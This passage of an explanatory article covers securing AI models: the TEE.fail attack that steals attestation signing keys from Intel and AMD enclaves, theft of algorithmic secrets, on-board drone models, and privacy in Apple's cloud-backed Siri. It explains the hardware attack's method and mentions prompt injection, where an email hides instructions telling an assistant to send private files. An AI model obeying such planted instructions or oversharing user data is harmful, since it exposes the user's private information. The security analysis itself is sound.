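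In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used this to steal the key that makes attestation trustworthy. To produce a signature, the processor does arithmetic with a secret number, a few binary digits at a time. For each group of digits, it looks up an entry in a table it has prepared in memory. If each group has two digits, the table has four entries, for 00, 01, 10 and 11. The attackers make a dictionary of the entries' encrypted forms. If they then see the processor read the third, first and fourth entries, they know that those digits of the secret number are 10, 00 and 11. They needed to watch only one signature to get the signing key.

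The researchers' equipment could watch only one memory channel, but Intel requires at least eight memory modules to enable these protections. They therefore modified the operating system's kernel to place the data they wanted on the module they were watching. They also forced the processor to use main memory instead of its internal cache. An attacker needs control of the server's software as well as physical access to the server, for three minutes according to a press report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

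Chuang and colleagues could use the stolen key to sign a false report for any processor. They presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own and ran a language-model application with no protection, while the checks indicated that it was protected. They also extracted other secret keys directly from protected programs on Intel and AMD servers.

They didn't extract a language model's weights. But in step 4 above, a false report could cause the owner's key system to send the decryption key to an unprotected machine, whose operator could then copy the weights. The attacker might not have to enter the owner's data center, because they could buy a server, extract its signing key at home and use it to impersonate an approved machine.

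A company can block that route by releasing keys only to particular processors in buildings it trusts. Chuang and colleagues report that several cryptocurrency services are adopting such checks. Cryptocurrency networks had been especially exposed because they often let anyone join with their own hardware, so a cheater may own the server.

### What the chip makers said, and what the walls add

Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the research applies to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6. Intel says it still doesn't promise to prevent physical attacks of this type. AMD takes the same position, according to Chuang and colleagues, and SC Media reports that neither company plans to issue a fix. Intel indicated to the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption on existing processors with an update.

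Intel's older technology for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because it changed the encryption every time the processor wrote to memory. Chuang and colleagues say the makers dropped this on servers to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. *TEE Anchor*, published in September 2026, still says a fix would require new hardware.

Published accounts also disagree about whether current hardware detects attempts to replace protected memory with an older copy. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* says that it does. Chuang and colleagues say that server processors lost this protection when makers redesigned the encryption. The benchmarking paper mainly measures speed, so a company whose security depends on this protection should test whether its hardware provides it.

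Encrypted hardware stops an attacker who has taken over the server's software from another country, while guards stop an attacker from fitting an interposer. *TEE Anchor* therefore describes machines in tightly guarded data centers as more resistant. The dangerous cases that remain are a technician with access to both the server and its software, or an attacker who fits the interposer before the server is delivered. RAND's list of attack routes includes insiders and suppliers, and its security levels SL4 and SL5 have rules for both.

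The same encrypted hardware gives much weaker protection when the adversary owns the machine. A company that sent its encrypted model to a customer's server room would be relying on the customer's honesty.

### Secrets that fit in a conversation

A trillion weights fill a terabyte, but Thiergart notes that an important, secret training technique can be just a couple of lines of code. Two hundred characters would pass through the one-megabyte-per-second connection in 0.2 milliseconds. An employee could also memorize them and walk out.

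Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call such secrets algorithmic insights. The term covers ways of designing, training and running models, but not the weights or the raw data. They adapted the 2024 framework with input from 20 experts, mostly gathered at a workshop in May 2025, and identified 44 ways to steal insights. The six new ones include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, getting an employee to talk, and learning things from people who have left the company.

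A company can't confine its methods to a few servers as it can the weights, because researchers discuss them in messages and meetings, engineers need them to write code, and managers see them in presentations. An internal coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may show a secret to an employee who isn't supposed to know it. Thiergart mentions a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. An employee could take documents about training methods in the same way.

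Outsiders can infer some of a company's insights without stealing anything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a model's outputs, speed and benchmark results may partly reveal its architecture. The idea of a reasoning model was easy to notice once people could use one. A subtle training trick may leave no visible sign, so a rival has to discover it independently or get it from the company's people or files. Stolen weights could also reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

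A thief needs chips, data and engineers to use a stolen method, but the method may improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who missed sixteen months of improvements would need four times as much computing power to reach the same performance.

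Protecting methods requires restricting people, mainly through compartmentalization, which gives each employee only the part of the work they need. For the highest level of security, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe isolated buildings, no remote work, limits on travel and possibly living quarters on site. Thiergart thinks that extreme compartmentalization would reduce productivity at AI companies too much, and that few engineers would agree to move to a data center in the desert.

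The experts in the 2026 report mostly agreed that defending against states required strong and expensive measures, but they disagreed about whether a company's secrets were worth the cost. Specialists in ordinary cybersecurity also doubted the value of soundproof rooms and shielding against radio emissions, which former intelligence staff generally considered essential. Part of this difference may come from what each group has seen, since few of the attacks these measures are meant to stop are publicly known.

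### Drones that can't call a data center

Some systems have to run their models on board. An enemy can jam a drone's radio link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies, and a drone that depended on a server could not then choose its next move. Even a working link causes delay. A drone flying at 30 meters per second travels 15 meters during a half-second wait for an answer. The drones in Zaporizhzhia avoided both problems by choosing their targets on board, but this exposed their software once investigators recovered one.

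OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the US defense department allows only cloud deployment. Under such terms, an enemy who shoots down a drone can't recover OpenAI's weights from it, and OpenAI can keep monitoring and updating the model. The department could use the model to study images or plan a route before a flight, but couldn't rely on it to steer the drone once the enemy started jamming the connection.

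A military could put a small model for recognizing landmarks on the drone and keep a general model in the data center. A captured drone would then reveal how it navigates, but not what else the military's AI can do. The military would do better not to make the small model by fine-tuning or distilling the large one, because an attack found on the small model might then work on the large one.

### Siri and the privacy of the person asking

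Running a model in a data center protects the company's secrets by moving the user's data onto the company's machines. This can affect users' privacy, as in Apple's 2026 plans for Siri, which the cryptographer Matthew Green discusses on his blog, Cryptography Engineering. To answer questions about a person's life, the new Siri would draw on messages, email and calendars, and send some of that data to servers running Google's Gemini models.

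Apple's protection, Private Cloud Compute, ran entirely on Apple's own chips when Apple introduced it in 2024. The phone encrypts a request for a particular server, which should delete the data after replying, and the design is supposed to prevent even Apple from reading it. Apple has since extended the system to Google's hardware. Green finds the details of the extension vague, but he thinks it is probably good enough to keep Apple and Google from reading what users send.

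His objection is about what happens after the model has read the data. Suppose someone asks Siri to arrange a business dinner for six, and it finds in old messages that a guest named Mike is allergic to Szechuan peppercorn and is having an affair. To choose a restaurant, Siri may send a search engine thirty facts about the guests, including ones the search doesn't need, such as the affair. The search company would then learn about it even though the protected hardware had worked perfectly.

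Strangers could also exploit the assistant, for example by sending an email with hidden instructions to send them private files. Leading models still sometimes follow such instructions. Green also worries that a government could require an assistant to report its user, or that a company could choose to have the assistant do so. Attestation would confirm that the approved program was running, but it wouldn't protect the user if that program was written to report them.

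A commenter on the post disputes Green's account of how Siri works. According to the comment, the phone selects which requests go to the cloud, neither the phone's models nor the cloud's can reach the public internet, and general knowledge comes from an index that Apple collected in advance. The commenter hadn't kept the sources and was waiting for Apple to publish the details. If the comment is right, Siri can't leak Mike's secrets through a web search. An app would still have to contact the restaurant to book the table, though, and the guests' privacy would depend on what information Siri passed to that app.
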